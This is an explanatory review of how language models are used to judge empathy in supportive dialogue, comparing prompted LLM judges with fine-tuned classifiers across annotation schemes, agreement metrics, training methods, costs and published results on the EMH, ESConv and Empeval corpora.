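# Language models as judges of empathy and other subjective qualities of dialogue: prompting compared with fine-tuned classifiers

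## What is being judged, and how agreement is measured

Researchers who study supportive conversation score dialogues for qualities such as empathy, warmth and understanding. Human scoring is slow and expensive, so many researchers now use language models, either as LLM judges or as fine-tuned classifiers. An LLM judge is a large general model, such as GPT-4 or Gemini, that rates a text according to instructions, with no further training. A fine-tuned classifier is a smaller model trained on human-labelled examples of one task. Developers use the scores to compare chatbots, give feedback to people who offer support, and train new models.

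Researchers usually test either method by measuring how well its output agrees with human labels, known as reference labels. Published results range from poor agreement to nearly the level of trained experts. Part of that variation comes from the models, but much of it comes from what researchers ask the human raters and how they calculate agreement.

### One reply, several questions

Suppose someone writes on a peer-support forum, "I am about to have an anxiety attack," and a stranger answers, "I understand how you feel. Everything will be fine." The post and both sentences of the reply are examples from *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020). Is the reply empathic?

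The reply is slightly empathetic in one sense, because it offers comfort and claims understanding, but it doesn't name a feeling or ask a question. Whether it helps is a separate question. Someone in the middle of a panic might feel less alone after reading it or might feel brushed off, and nobody can tell which from the text alone.

Expressed empathy is what a supporter says or does in the text to convey empathy. Perceived empathy is how far the recipient feels understood and cared for, or how far an outside rater thinks the recipient would. Either can occur without the other. Xu and Jiang (2024), in *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, measured both in customer-service conversations. For expressed empathy, they recorded which of 16 intents an utterance carried, such as apologising or asking for details. For perceived empathy, they had raters score engagement,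 understanding, sympathy and helpfulness from 1 to 5. They note that a clarifying question may seem empathic from a therapist but neutral from a customer-service agent.

The supporter's private feelings are a third thing, and a transcript is poor evidence of them. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found almost no relation between people's reports of how empathic they had been and an LLM judge's scores of their messages.

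Psychologists also divide empathy by content. Affective empathy is an emotional response to another person's feelings, as in "I feel really sad for you". Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding those feelings, as in "This must be terrifying". Some accounts, including the one in the 2026 study, add motivational empathy, which means caring about the other person and being willing to make an effort for them. If raters are asked to judge "empathy" without a definition, even careful ones can weight these kinds differently.

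### Four annotation schemes

Four schemes recur in the research on judges, and they put quite different questions to the rater.

*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of 24,850 short conversations between pairs of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. One worker described a situation connected with one of 32 emotion words, such as "proud" or "afraid", and then talked about it with a second worker who had seen neither the word nor the description. The emotion words describe the feelings of the person telling the story, not the quality of the replies. The team collected empathy ratings only when it tested chatbots on the data. Raters judged how much the responses showed "understanding of the feelings of the person talking about their experience", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much),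 and rated relevance and fluency on the same scale.

EPITOME, which Sharma and colleagues devised for online mental health forums, covers only expressed empathy. It divides expressed empathy into three parts, each scored 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong).

- Emotional reactions are expressions of warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" is weak because it only hints at an emotion; "I feel really sad for you" names one and is strong.
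- Interpretations communicate an understanding of the other person's state. "I understand how you feel" is weak, and "This must be terrifying" is strong.
- Explorations probe for what the person has not said. "What happened?" is weak, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong.

The stranger's reply to the anxious poster therefore scores 1, 1 and 0. A reply that only gives advice, such as "Try talking to friends", scores 0 on all three. The labelled corpus has 10,143 pairs of post and reply. The 3,081 pairs from Reddit are public, and later papers often call them EMH (Empathy Mental Health). Most labels are zeros. Of the Reddit replies, 84% contain no exploration and only 5% contain a strong emotional reaction.

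The Perceived Empathy scheme comes from an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), reported in *AI can help people feel heard*. According to Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, 501 participants recorded an account of a complex personal situation, received a written reply from another participant or from Microsoft's Bing Chat, and rated how heard it made them feel. A separate group of raters then answered nine questions about each reply on a scale from 1 to 7. Six questions were about how much the reply would make the discloser feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The other three were about emotional support, practical support and the effort that went into writing the reply. Most of the scheme's labels are therefore outsiders' predictions of how the discloser would feel, despite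 the name. The nine answers also overlap heavily, so doing well on eight of them is weaker evidence of a judge's ability than doing well on eight independent tests would be.

Kumar and colleagues introduced Lend an Ear, in which raters score six behaviours across a whole conversation, each from 1 to 5. Three are desirable in a supporter (validating emotions, encouraging the partner to elaborate, and paraphrasing to show understanding), and three are undesirable (giving unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, and dismissing the partner's emotions). The 2026 study subtracts the sum of the undesirable ratings from the sum of the desirable ones, giving a total between −12 and 12. In its conversations a language model plays the person in trouble, so no human recipient can report how much empathy they perceived.

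These schemes can score the same sentence in opposite ways. EPITOME counts "I also have anxiety attacks at times which makes me really terrified" as a strong interpretation, because describing a similar experience conveys understanding. A Lend an Ear rater could well mark it down for shifting attention to the supporter. The schemes are even less consistent about advice, which earns no credit under EPITOME, counts as practical support under Perceived Empathy, and lowers the total under Lend an Ear if nobody asked for it. A model that applies one coherent definition of empathy could therefore do well on one of these datasets and badly on another.

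Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, sorted 18 labelling tasks by how closely the labels follow a definition of empathy. They call a task direct if its labels are the components of the definition, abstract if the labels combine those components into a broad rating, and adjacent if the labels record something related to empathy. EPITOME is detailed but still counts as abstract, because outside annotators reduce each component to none, weak or strong. The emotion words in EmpatheticDialogues are adjacent, so a classifier that predicts them well is detecting emotion, and its accuracy is not evidence that it can judge empathy.

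### Whose labels

The choice of rater matters as much as the wording of the question. Most public labels come from crowdworkers, whose training varies widely. Sharma and colleagues trained eight freelancers through phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. Kumar and colleagues found no account of any training for EmpatheticDialogues. The number of raters per label also varies. One person assigned each EPITOME label, while each Perceived Empathy label averages ratings from two to four people.

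Trained experts are scarcer. Two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, labelled 200 conversations, 50 from each scheme, and the team used the median of their ratings as its reference. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) used three raters with formal psychiatric training. Experts also disagree with one another, so neither team treats expert labels as the truth.

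Only the people in a conversation can report first-hand how much empathy they perceived, but researchers rarely ask them. Sharma and colleagues considered it difficult and ethically risky to collect ratings from people in distress, so they measured expressed empathy instead. Xu and Jiang had outside raters score how customers would perceive each utterance. They acknowledged that these raters may be wrong, and added that customers' own feedback suffers from response biases. Self-reports come closest to measuring directly whether people feel heard, but people may rate a stranger who tried to help them too favorably out of politeness.

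### Measures of agreement

Measured agreement between a judge and a human rater can depend heavily on the metric. In an invented example, a human rater scores 100 replies on the 0-1-2 scale, giving 80 a 0, 15 a 1 and 5 a 2. Three judges score the same replies.

The constant judge answers 0 every time. The shifted judge distinguishes the same levels as the human but numbers them 1, 2 and 3, so every score is one point too high. The attentive judge matches the human on 65 of the zeros, 11 of the ones and 3 of the twos. It scores the other 15 zeros as 1. Of the other four ones, it scores three as 0 and one as 2. It scores the other two twos as 1.

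Accuracy is the share of labels that match exactly. The constant judge, which ignores the text, scores 80%, higher than the attentive judge's 79%.

The F1 score is calculated separately for each label. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of replies given the label that deserved it) and recall (the share of replies deserving the label that received it). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones. For the label 0, the constant judge has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Its F1 is zero for the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is 0.30. The attentive judge has a macro-F1 of 0.69.

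Some judges do give the same answer every time in practice. Two of the older neural networks that Sharma and colleagues trained as baselines scored 85.58% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 30.74 out of 100 on Reddit explorations, exactly what answering 0 every time would give.

F1 also has weaknesses on rating scales, because it treats small and large errors the same. Random guessing scores lower on a seven-point scale than on a three-point one, so F1 values from different schemes are hard to compare. Some researchers split the scale in two and compute F1 on the two resulting categories. For one Perceived Empathy question, Kumar and colleagues found that the F1 between an expert and the crowd ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on where they split the same ratings.

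Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels, and $p_e$ is the share expected if both raters assigned labels independently while keeping their overall proportions of 0s, 1s and 2s. For the constant judge, $p_e = 0.80 \times 1 = 0.80$, the same as $p_o$, so kappa is zero. For the attentive judge, $p_e$ is 0.588 and kappa is 0.49.

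Weighted kappa also takes account of the size of each error, which suits an ordered scale:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{i+}\,p_{+j}}$$

The term $p_{ij}$ is the share of replies to which the human gives $i$ and the judge gives $j$, while $p_{i+}$ is the human's overall share of $i$ scores and $p_{+j}$ is the judge's overall share of $j$ scores. With the common quadratic weights, $w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$, a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. The attentive judge makes only one-point errors, and its weighted kappa rises to 0.66.

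Every version of kappa depends on how the labels are distributed, so the same value can mean different things on two datasets. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* recommends publishing the distribution and a figure not corrected for chance, such as the proportion of agreement. Kumar and colleagues also use the kappa between experts on the same question as a benchmark, which is probably more useful than any fixed threshold.

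Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but works for any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings. It estimates the disagreement expected by chance from all raters' pooled scores. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that alpha does not distinguish a rater's steady bias from random error.

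Pearson correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It ignores whether one set is higher overall than the other, so the shifted judge gets a 1 even though none of its labels match. The correlation is undefined for the constant judge because its scores never vary.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, comes in a form that ignores a constant difference between raters and a form that penalises it. Both start by splitting the variation in the scores into mean squares. $MS_R$ reflects differences between replies, $MS_C$ differences between the raters' average levels, and $MS_E$ whatever remains. With $n$ replies and $k$ raters, consistency is

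$$ICC(C,1) = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)\,MS_E}$$

and absolute agreement is

$$ICC(A,1) = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)\,MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_C - MS_E)}$$

For the human and the shifted judge, $k = 2$ and $n = 100$. The differences between replies give $MS_R = 0.58$. The one-point gap between the raters gives $MS_C = 50$, and because the gap never varies, $MS_E = 0$. Consistency is therefore $0.58/0.58 = 1$, while absolute agreement is $0.58/(0.58 + 1) = 0.37$, which is in the range below 0.50 that Badawi and colleagues, following convention, call poor. Consistency well above absolute agreement indicates that a rater has a steady bias, and *Intraclass correlation*, a methods paper, recommends reporting both.

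| Measure | Constant judge | Shifted judge | Attentive judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 0% | 79% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | −0.15 | 0.49 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Pearson correlation | undefined | 1 | 0.67 |
| ICC, consistency | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

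The intended use determines which measure matters, and therefore which judge in the table looks best. The shifted judge suits someone who wants to sort replies from worst to best, because it ranks them perfectly. But it would never raise an alert for someone who wants to catch every reply with a score of 0.

### Single replies and whole systems

All of these figures measure item-level agreement, which is agreement on single replies. Many studies use an easier test, system-level agreement, which is whether the judge ranks chatbots in the same order as humans do when each chatbot's scores are averaged over many replies. System-level agreement can be high even when item-level agreement is low.

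Random errors tend to cancel in an average. Suppose a judge's scores differ from human scores by normally distributed random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. Given two replies whose human scores differ by 0.2, the judge picks the better one about 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Over 1,000 replies per chatbot, the error in each average shrinks to about 0.03 of a point, and the judge will almost always rank two chatbots correctly if their human averages differ by 0.2. Averaging does not remove systematic errors. If the judge scores every reply half a point too high, the ranking is still correct, but every average is half a point too high. If it overrates only long replies, the wordier chatbot may be ranked first when it should not be, however many replies are averaged.

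Badawi and colleagues measure agreement at the system level. Their judges scored replies to 1,000 conversations, but the team averaged the scores for each model's replies over all the conversations before computing any ICC. Each coefficient is therefore based on nine models rather than thousands of replies. Chance can have a large effect with only nine data points, and the team reports a confidence interval for each coefficient, computed by repeatedly resampling the models.

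Wide gaps in quality also make agreement easier, even when the items are single conversations. Kumar and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of conversations that an LLM judge had already scored. People preferred the higher-scored conversation 51% of the time when the totals differed by one point and 93% of the time when they differed by ten. The human and LLM rankings of all 150 conversations correlated at 0.85. A correlation that high is good support for a leaderboard, but much weaker support for telling a trainee counsellor that today's conversation was one point better than yesterday's.

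## How prompted judges and fine-tuned classifiers work

In the earlier example, an anxious poster writes "I am about to have an anxiety attack" and gets the reply "I understand how you feel. Everything will be fine." The correct EPITOME score for interpretations is 1, because the responder claims to understand the poster's feelings but doesn't name any.

### Prompting a general model

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, altered the internal activity of three open models to make their replies more empathic, and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as one of their judges. Their prompt for interpretations has five parts:

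- a role ("expert annotator for empathic responses") and a warning not to reward length
- the post and the reply
- a question, which asks whether the reply communicates an understanding of the poster's experiences and feelings
- the allowed answers: 0 for no, 1 for yes, and 2 for yes with something stronger, such as paraphrasing the feeling or describing a similar experience
- an output format, which allows only the label's abbreviation and one digit.

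Emotional reactions and explorations have their own prompts. Xu and Jiang wrote a similar prompt for GPT-4, with sample sentences for the weak and strong levels. Their sample of a weak interpretation is "I understand how you feel", so GPT-4 only has to match the wording to rate that reply. Few real replies match a sample so closely.

To answer, the model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose the probabilities for the digit are 0.08 for 0, 0.67 for 1 and 0.25 for 2. At a temperature setting of 0, the software picks the most probable digit, 1. At a temperature of 1, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one run in four returns a 2. A researcher who can see the probabilities can also compute an expected score, which here is 0.67 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.17. This score preserves the information that 2 was more likely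 than 0.

Some new models return only these probabilities, without any text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls them decision models and tests two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The user still describes the label in words and supplies no training examples.

A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt adds worked examples. Xu and Jiang used one example for each level, so three for EPITOME. The examples show roughly where the line between weak and strong falls, which a definition may leave vague. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the definitions, annotation rules and worked examples, so that it had the same information as the human annotators.

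A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning before the label, for example that the reply claims understanding but names no feeling. This gives a reviewer something to check, but it doesn't reliably improve the label. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tested four commercial models on two datasets. Adding five examples to the prompt raised every model's score on both datasets, whereas chain-of-thought usually lowered it, with GPT-5-nano falling from 0.583 to 0.323 on one dataset. The tasks were quite different from judging empathy, but the results are a reason to test a reasoning prompt before adopting it. Many current models also generate reasoning by default, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that using a high reasoning setting didn't change their main conclusions.

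### Scores, comparisons and panels

A single prompt can request one label or many. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) showed its judges one client message and one reply, and asked for ten ratings at once. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations...*, judged chatbot replies to simulated users with psychosis, asking about one criterion at a time. Judging 64 replies on seven yes/no criteria took 448 queries per judge, and they repeated these queries with 25 random seeds. Separate queries are meant to prevent halo effects, where an impression of one quality affects the ratings of others. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their judges both ways and reached the same main conclusions.

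Instead of scoring one reply, a judge can choose between two. The prompt would then contain the post, the original reply as A, and perhaps "This must be terrifying" as B, and ask which communicates more understanding. Researchers often turn many such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply a strength $s$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

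A reply whose strength is one unit higher than another's should win 73% of the time. A judge's tendency to score everything too high doesn't affect the comparison, because it raises both replies equally. But the strengths are only relative, so the best of 100 replies might still be poor. Comparing every pair among 100 replies takes 4,950 queries, or 9,900 if the researcher shows each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position. EPITOME requires an absolute score of 0, 1 or 2, so its judges score each reply separately.

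A panel combines several judges. According to Reese and colleagues, panels usually take a majority vote on yes/no questions and an average on scales. *STRIDE-ED* (2026), which used a panel to filter training data for empathetic chatbots, gave more weight to the more reliable models and subtracted a penalty based on how well the judges agreed.

Panels are useful to the extent that their judges make different mistakes. If three judges each err on 20% of yes/no items, and their errors are independent, their majority vote errs on only 10.4% ($3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3$). If they all err on the same items, the vote still errs on 20%. Rao and Callison-Burch's results are closer to the second case. When Jev was confident and wrong, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50% expected from independent errors. Reese and colleagues' panel did no better than its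 best member.

### Training an encoder

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) and do not generate text. Their developers pre-trained them to predict words hidden in a large body of text. Both are small by current standards. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) lists RoBERTa's base version at 125 million parameters and its large version at 355 million.

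To build a classifier, a researcher adds one layer on top. The encoder produces a vector $h$ that summarises the reply, 768 numbers long in the base version, and the new layer turns it into one raw score per label, $z = Wh + b$. A softmax function converts the raw scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If the raw scores for our item are 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 are 0.23, 0.63 and 0.14, and the classifier returns a 1.

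During training, the program compares these probabilities with the human label. The standard penalty is cross-entropy, $-\ln p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability given to the correct label. Here it is $-\ln 0.63 = 0.46$. The program then slightly adjusts the weights of both the encoder and the new layer to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole training set several times. Such a classifier learns whatever pattern connects the replies to the labels, including any unwritten habits of the annotators, without ever receiving a definition of interpretations.

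The simplest way to include the post is to join it to the reply in one sequence. Sharma and colleagues used two RoBERTa encoders instead, one for the post and one for the reply. They first continued the pre-training on millions of posts and replies from TalkLife, a peer-support platform. An attention step then connects the two encoders:

$$a = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{e^{(R)}\,{e^{(S)}}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)e^{(S)}, \qquad h^{(R)} = e^{(R)} + a$$

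Here $e^{(R)}$ holds the vectors for the reply's tokens, $e^{(S)}$ holds those for the post's tokens, and $d$ is 768. For each token in the reply, such as "understand", the softmax assigns weights to the tokens of the post, such as "anxiety" and "attack". The model adds the weighted average of the post's vectors to the reply token's own vector, so the reply's vectors also carry information about the post.

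Two layers use the result. One predicts the label, and the other predicts whether each token belongs to the rationale, the part of the reply that justifies the label. The model learns to identify rationales from passages the annotators highlighted. For our item, the rationale should be "I understand how you feel". The training loss combines both tasks, with full weight on the label and half weight on the rationale.

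Rationales are useful for feedback because they show a supporter which phrase justifies the score. They are less reliable for explaining the classifier's decision, because the label layer doesn't have to rely on the highlighted words. Training on rationales improved the labels only slightly.

Removing the post altogether also reduced performance surprisingly little. On Reddit, macro-F1 fell from 62.6 to 62.4 for interpretations, from 74.5 to 71.5 for emotional reactions, and by eight points for explorations. The classifier therefore judges interpretations mostly from the wording of the reply, so a fluent reply that misreads the post might still score well.

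*Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) still uses this design. It trained a separate RoBERTa classifier for each of two kinds of empathy, to predict whether a patient's question calls for that kind.

The two kinds of judge can give very different scores to the same text. Ha and colleagues scored 200 unaltered replies from Llama 3.1, an open model, with both EPITOME classifiers and a prompted GPT-5-mini. The average score for interpretations, out of a maximum of 2, was 0.46 from the classifier and 1.88 from GPT-5-mini. Nobody labelled those replies by hand, so it is unclear which average is closer to what people would give. The classifier was trained on forum replies written by people, which may differ a lot from a chatbot's.

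### Instruction finetuning

Instruction finetuning combines a written prompt with training on labels. Xu and Jiang applied it to Flan-T5, a family of open Google text-generation models already trained on many tasks written as instructions. Their prompt template has four fields. The intent gives the task, which is to judge one particular utterance. The definition explains the label, and they left it out when the label was self-explanatory. The domain gives the type of conversation, such as emotional support or customer service. The options list the permitted answers.

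The labels 0, 1 and 2 become the words "no", "weak" and "strong". For our item, training raises the probability that Flan-T5 generates "weak" after the prompt. To score a new reply, the program picks whichever permitted answer the trained model rates most probable, so the result is always one of those answers. Xu and Jiang used the same template for zero-shot prompting. The idea is that the model starts with some knowledge of what words like "strong" and "compassion" mean, whereas an encoder's new layer starts from random numbers.

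Updating every weight takes a lot of compute and memory for larger models. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

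### Context, several labels and rare labels

An EPITOME item is one post and one reply, but most conversations are longer. Xu and Jiang gave their models a window of up to seven utterances: the one to be judged, the three before it and the three after. The later utterances help because a customer's next message may show whether an explanation worked, but a system that monitors conversations live can't use them.

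An utterance can also carry several labels, as when one message apologises and asks for details. Xu and Jiang therefore trained one classifier per label: three for EPITOME, seven for ESConv (a public set of emotional-support conversations) and 20 for their customer-service data. They trained each classifier on five different splits of its dataset, so the customer-service data alone required 100 runs of each model. The equivalent for an LLM judge is one prompt per label.

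Rare labels are a harder problem. Only 104 of the 3,081 Reddit replies contain a weak exploration, while 2,600 contain none. With ordinary cross-entropy, the many easy zeros can outweigh the few difficult cases. Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for finding objects in images, shrinks the penalty on items the model already gets right:

$$FL(p_t) = -(1 - p_t)^{\gamma}\,\ln p_t$$

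When $\gamma$ is 0, this is cross-entropy, and a common choice for $\gamma$ is 2. Suppose 96 of 100 replies have the common label, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.9 for each of them. The other four have a rare label, and the model gives it a probability of only 0.2.

| | Penalty per common item | Penalty per rare item | Rare items' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 1.609 | 39% |
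| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.001 | 1.030 | 98% |

Focal loss depends on how difficult an item is for the model, not directly on how rare its label is. If an annotator mislabelled a common item, the model will probably give the annotator's label a low probability, so that item will also keep most of its penalty.

LDAM (label-distribution-aware margin) loss uses the label counts directly. During training it subtracts a margin from the raw score of the correct label, so the model has to favour that label by more than it otherwise would. The margin for label $j$ is

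$$\Delta_j = \frac{C}{n_j^{1/4}}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of training examples with that label and $C$ is a constant that the researcher sets. With the Reddit counts, the margin for a weak exploration is 2.24 times the margin for no exploration. Both methods improved on cross-entropy in Xu and Jiang's customer-service data, but by less than one point of macro-F1.

### Labels, cost and control

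A zero-shot judge needs no labelled examples to run, although a researcher still needs some to check it. The number a classifier needs depends on the task. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, trained small models on growing samples until they matched zero-shot prompting. The small models needed 30 to 40 examples on four tasks with several categories, such as sorting news by topic, 350 on three tasks with two categories, and 4,250 to answer yes/no questions about a passage. Results also varied between training runs, and accounting for this variation often at least doubled the number needed. The strongest prompted models in the test were in the GPT-4o mini class, so a small model would probably need more examples to match current ones. Bucher and Martini found that the benefit of extra examples levelled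 off between 200 and 500.

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) give the most recent figures. They substituted Jev for the models in 24 published papers and picked 13 tasks on which Jev with only a prompt did worse than the paper's own method. They then measured how much of the gap 500 training labels could close, using a few hundred more labels to choose between versions.

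| Approach | Median cost to build | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev with its probabilities recalibrated | $0.04 | 23% |
| Jev with recalibration and automatically rewritten questions | $1.66 | 72% |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.37 GPU-hours | 59% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with LoRA | 1.03 GPU-hours | 97% |

None of the 13 tasks is about empathy, though three are graded ratings of essays. For EPITOME, 500 labels might be too few. In a random 500 of the Reddit replies, the classifier would have only about 17 examples of weak explorations to learn from.

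Running costs are low for every method. Rao and Callison-Burch's set of 5,003 judgements, some of them ratings of dialogue, cost six cents with Jev. The LLM judges cost from 29 times (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 325 times (Gemini 3.8 Flash) as much, or roughly $0.37 to $4.10 per 1,000 judgements. For comparison, *EmplifAI* (2026) paid three crowdworkers ¥500 each to rate ten Japanese dialogues, or ¥150 (about a dollar) per dialogue.

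The difference between methods matters more on large datasets. Sharma and colleagues applied their classifiers to 235,000 interactions on TalkLife. Giving each interaction three labels requires 705,000 judgements, which would cost about $260 to $2,900 with the LLM judges above. Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds*, labelled 10,000 survey answers in 12 minutes with a RoBERTa classifier on one modest GPU. At that speed, 705,000 judgements would take about 14 hours.

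Some teams run a cheap model first and send only the uncertain items to a more expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this saves money but improves accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, because the judges tend to be wrong about the same items.

Privacy depends on where the model runs. For privacy reasons, Xu and Jiang did not send their company's customer conversations to GPT-4. Šuppa and Kopčan report that OpenAI keeps logs of requests for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, while two other vendors' models were available through services that retain nothing. A classifier can run on the researcher's own computers, and so can a prompted open model such as Qwen3.8-27B if the hardware is powerful enough.

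Labels from commercial judges are also hard to reproduce exactly. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent identical requests to Jev twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed, nearly all of them low-confidence. Vendors can also change or withdraw a model, and some fix the temperature, as with Luna, which runs only at 1. A saved classifier always gives the same text the same label, but retraining it from a different random starting point can change its labels. On one of Šuppa and Kopčan's tasks, the encoder's score had a standard deviation of 9.5 points across runs.

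The LLM judge has its clearest advantage when the definition changes. Suppose a team decides that describing one's own anxiety attacks should no longer count as a strong interpretation. The team can update an LLM judge by deleting a phrase from the prompt, but to update a classifier it has to recheck the 1,321 strong interpretations in the Reddit corpus and train the classifier again. Either way, the team needs some newly labelled replies to find out whether the change worked.

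However, a prompt can only include rules that someone has put into words. Šuppa and Kopčan added sentences to Jev's questions that spelled out the annotators' unstated conventions, and scores rose by 2.5 points on average. The full set of questions that their program developed from labelled examples added 14.4 points.

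## Prompting and fine-tuning compared on human-labelled dialogues

Xu and Jiang made the most direct comparison of the two methods on dialogue. They scored prompted models and fine-tuned classifiers against the same human labels on three corpora, and the classifiers did better on all three. GPT-4, which they ran on only two of the corpora, was less accurate on both than a baseline that always gives the most common label. Later studies favour classifiers less consistently, mainly because some test them on text unlike their training data.

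### Three corpora

EMH is the public Reddit part of EPITOME. The other two corpora consist of longer conversations.

ESConv has about 1,300 conversations in which one crowdworker plays a person seeking help and another plays the supporter. Labels on 18,356 utterances identify the supporter's strategy: question, restatement, reflection of feelings, self-disclosure, reassurance, suggestion or information. A cold question and a kind one get the same label, because the labels record the type of strategy and not how empathic the supporter is.

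Empeval is the private customer-service corpus, with 1,833 conversations and one judged utterance in each. Two raters answered every question, agreeing 90.23% of the time with a Cohen's kappa of 0.615. Xu and Jiang counted an intent as present only if both raters had marked it. They also turned the four 1-to-5 ratings of perceived empathy into yes/no labels, where "yes" required a high score from both raters. They report a cut-off of above 4, but their numbers fit only a cut-off of 4 or above, because 93% of utterances were labelled "yes" for engagement, where the average rating is 3.99.

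Empeval is the only one of the three with labels for perceived empathy, which was related to expressed empathy but distinct from it. Utterances that expressed sympathy averaged 3.48 for perceived sympathy, compared with 3.04 for the rest. Apologies made little difference (3.12 compared with 3.07). Perceived helpfulness correlated most strongly with the raters' estimate of customer satisfaction (0.58), and perceived sympathy correlated least (0.10). In customer service, a judge that detects only sympathetic wording would therefore miss most of what correlates with customer satisfaction.

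### GPT-4 against the classifiers

Xu and Jiang split each corpus five times into 80% for training and 20% for testing, without dividing any conversation between the two. They fine-tuned encoders and Flan-T5 models, and retrained three earlier classifiers, including the one by Sharma and colleagues. For prompting, they used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (GPT-4-0613) and two open models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2. They wrote three sets of prompts and kept the set that performed best on 100 held-out items.

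The table gives macro-F1 followed by accuracy, both out of 100 and averaged over each corpus's labels. The first row, calculated from the published label counts, shows what a judge would score by always giving the most common answer.

| Method | EMH | ESConv | Empeval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label every time | 26.7 / 67.7 | 46.9 / 88.3 | 46.4 / 86.9 |
| Sharma and colleagues' classifier, retrained | 71.4 / 85.8 | 70.7 / 90.9 | 68.6 / 88.4 |
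| RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | 76.0 / 87.5 | 71.4 / 90.6 | 75.5 / 91.5 |
| Flan-T5-Large, instruction-finetuned | 74.8 / 88.2 | 75.3 / 91.2 | 77.2 / 92.1 |
| Flan-T5-XL, instruction-finetuned | 77.0 / 88.9 | 75.1 / 91.6 | 78.3 / 92.5 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, zero-shot | 42.9 / 62.6 | 61.5 / 77.1 | 64.3 / 79.7 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 45.4 / 65.1 | 67.3 / 82.5 | not run |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 45.5 / 61.3 | 61.2 / 73.5 | not run |

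On both corpora where Xu and Jiang ran GPT-4, its accuracy is below the first row's but its macro-F1 is well above it, so its labels did depend on the text. It found many of the rarer labels, but its errors on the common one lowered its accuracy.

On ESConv, even the best classifier is only 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the same baseline of always answering "no". On Empeval, Flan-T5-XL's accuracy of 92.5% is close to the rate at which the two raters agreed with each other. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because each label combines both raters' answers, but they suggest that there is little room for improvement.

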